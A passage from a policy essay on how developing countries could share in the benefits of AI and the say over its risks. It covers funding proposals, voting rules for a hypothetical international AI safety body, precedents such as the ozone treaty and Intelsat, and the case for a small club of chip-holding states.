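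A company can open its AI models to a new country in a day and withdraw access just as easily. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country might build its public services around a foreign model and then have to accept unrelated demands to keep it. A powerful state could also restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then present lifting that restriction as a benefit. Contracts with several suppliers, long notice periods and models that governments can run themselves would reduce these risks, but self-run models also make misuse harder to stop.

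Money is safer to share and gives recipients more freedom, but it is harder to get. Only five of 31 rich countries gave more than the UN's aid target in 2023. Under the proposed Windfall Clause, companies would promise in advance to donate part of any enormous future profits, because the promise is easier to make before the money exists. OpenAI once had a similar arrangement, a cap on investors' returns, but dropped it in 2025. Another proposal is for an international fund to buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends.

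*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* recommends wide international shareholding in the companies that build AGI. This would be easier to arrange than a treaty, but the poorest countries could buy the fewest shares. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes taxing AI use by the token, the small unit of text a model processes. If governments collected the tax where customers live, poor countries would get revenue without relying on donors, though their citizens would probably pay more for AI.

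*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends development funds modelled on the GEF and technology sharing modelled on TRIPS. Developing countries have complained about both for three decades, so these precedents may not reassure them.

Forethought's more specific plan reserves 10 percent of the AGI project's shares for countries in good standing, half divided equally among them and half by population. If every UN member outside the nine founders qualified and the project one day paid out $1 trillion, these countries would receive $100 billion. Barbados would get about $270 million, or more than $900 per person. India would get about $10 billion, or roughly $7 per person. A formula based only on population would give Barbados about $4 million. So the G77's members would have to settle their own disagreement over the formula before they could agree on what to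 ask for.

### A vote among 100 states

Voting rules would determine whether developing countries could defend any of these terms. In a hypothetical organization with 100 members, country A has 75 percent of the members' combined AI computing power and B has 15 percent, close to the American and Chinese shares that Epoch AI estimated for May 2025. C, D and E have 2 percent each, and the other 95 countries share the remaining 4 percent.

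The members are voting on whether to require companies to let outside inspectors test frontier models before release. Every member votes, and a tie counts as a defeat. The table compares four voting rules, including two kinds of double majority.

| Voting rule | Needed to adopt the safety rule | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 51 states | Any 50 states |
| Votes weighted by computing power | More than half of the computing power | A alone |
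| Double majority of states and computing power | 51 states, and more than half of the computing power | A alone, or any 50 states |
| Double majority of two groups | Three of the five countries with most computing power, and 48 of the other 95 | Any three of the five, or any 48 of the 95 |

With one vote per state, the 95 could impose the rule on A. But A could leave or refuse to join, and the rule would then cover only a quarter of the computing power. With votes weighted by computing power, A could adopt or reject any rule against the wishes of all 99 others, so B, the second AI power, would have no more influence over the outcome than the smallest member.

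A double majority of states and computing power addresses the fear of imposed standards by protecting the 95 from rules written by A. But it does not help them impose safety rules on A, which still has a veto. That veto matters more here than in a fund such as the GEF, where blocking a grant leaves the money unspent. If a safety rule is blocked, companies carry on without it.

The fourth rule in the table is the only one that prevents A from blocking a safety rule alone and also prevents the 95 from outvoting A on their own. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, offers a partial precedent. A two-thirds majority in its council is not enough if a majority in one of its interest groups objects. But A would probably refuse to join on these terms. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that major states would insist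 on enough votes to block new rules, because others might combine to slow down their chips or force them to share technology.

The threshold matters as much as the weights, as *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system* (2025) shows for the IMF. Most decisions by the IMF's governors need half of the votes, but some important ones need 85 percent, and the United States alone has enough votes to block those. In the imaginary organization, A would need to find five more percentage points of support if the threshold were 80 percent. At 90 percent, B would have a veto too.

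B's veto would then depend on how the organization counted chips. Epoch AI's 15 percent for China is based on where large clusters are located. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the computing power of leading AI chips at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. The two estimates cover different sets of chips, and neither is obviously the right basis for votes.

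Forethought's plan also has a double majority, but both counts favour rich countries. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could settle ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model's weights (its trained parameters), would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the nine founding members. The other eight founders, including Britain, Japan and Germany, would share 15 percent, bringing the nine to 67 percent, just enough to make even major decisions without any developing country's vote. Forethought admits that this is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world, but thinks it may be the only feasible way to keep one country from making every decision.

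A possible model for a global safety organization is Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. *Lit review of some international organisations* describes a compromise in Intelsat's early rules. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, which required some European support. After 60 days the extra share fell to 8.5 percent, which the United States could find without Europe. A safety organization could use a similar delay to give developing countries time to object to an urgent rule without letting them block it permanently. Those countries might well reply that being able to delay a rule is not the same as having a vote on it.

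### Where the comparison breaks down

The ozone fund could pay for new coolants with little concern that people would use the technology as a weapon. A capable AI model, however, can help people attack computer networks or develop biological weapons, and once its developer has let anyone download it, nobody can take it back. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing technology may encourage a lagging country to join a race it would otherwise have avoided.

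This is a good reason not to copy the ozone fund's technology transfers, but a weak argument against sharing money, single-purpose software, such as a tool for diagnosing crop disease, or supervised access to stronger models. The G77 may also suspect that the danger is an excuse, as some of its members did with export controls on nuclear and biological equipment. Including scientists from developing countries in testing would make a refusal to share a model more credible, but it would also give more people access to dangerous findings.

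A small group of countries could also act sooner than a global body and invite others later. The Kyoto Protocol took about three years to negotiate and another seven to enter into force, while AI companies release major new models several times a year.

However, a body with wide membership does not have to be slow. Under the ozone treaty, members can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers by a double-majority vote. The new limits bind all members after about six months, without new ratification. An AI treaty could let members update testing rules in the same way. But governments would still have to negotiate the treaty first, and six months may be too long for a newly discovered danger.

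Climate change hurts poor countries most, so they can demand compensation from the countries that caused it. But an AI system that escaped human control might threaten rich countries as much as poor ones. Rich countries would then have their own reason to prevent it, and poor countries would benefit from the protection even if they weren't paid to accept it.

Countries that share the danger from AI would not necessarily share the profits. A government whose companies earn hundreds of billions of dollars from AI may accept a risk that a government with no AI industry would reject. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sets out the related fairness argument that people who bear some of the risk should also receive some of the benefits. The same reasoning supports giving them a say in how much risk to take. The dispute over virus samples shows that shared danger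 does not guarantee agreement.

The most serious challenge to the comparison is that an AI agreement may not need many members. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty whose executive council would initially consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. They have most of the computing power, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. If the United States and China agreed to stop a dangerous line of research, and Taiwan cooperated, they could probably stop most of it without the consent of countries such as Brazil or Kenya. Kennan made a similar case for a club of polluters in 1970, but the case is stronger for AI because advanced chips are concentrated in far fewer countries than emissions and forests were.

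How long such a club would work depends on whether computing power and talent stay where they are. Chips are small and valuable, and Epoch AI cites an estimate that smugglers sent more than 100,000 advanced ones to China in 2024, despite American controls. Companies could also move data centres to a country outside the agreement, and more efficient training methods would let them use fewer chips. Researchers can move too. Forethought lists access to foreign talent as one reason for the United States to join an international project, and suggests that other countries could threaten to ban their citizens from working on American projects. Such a threat would give India, for example, more leverage than its share of computing power suggests.

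A small agreement might therefore help for a while, but its members would later need help from governments that had no part in writing it, as the ozone treaty's members needed India and China. The founders of an AI agreement could offer a set amount of money at the start and a date by which new members would get a vote on the rules. They would be paying for cooperation they might not need, but if they waited until data centres had moved, the host countries could ask for much more.
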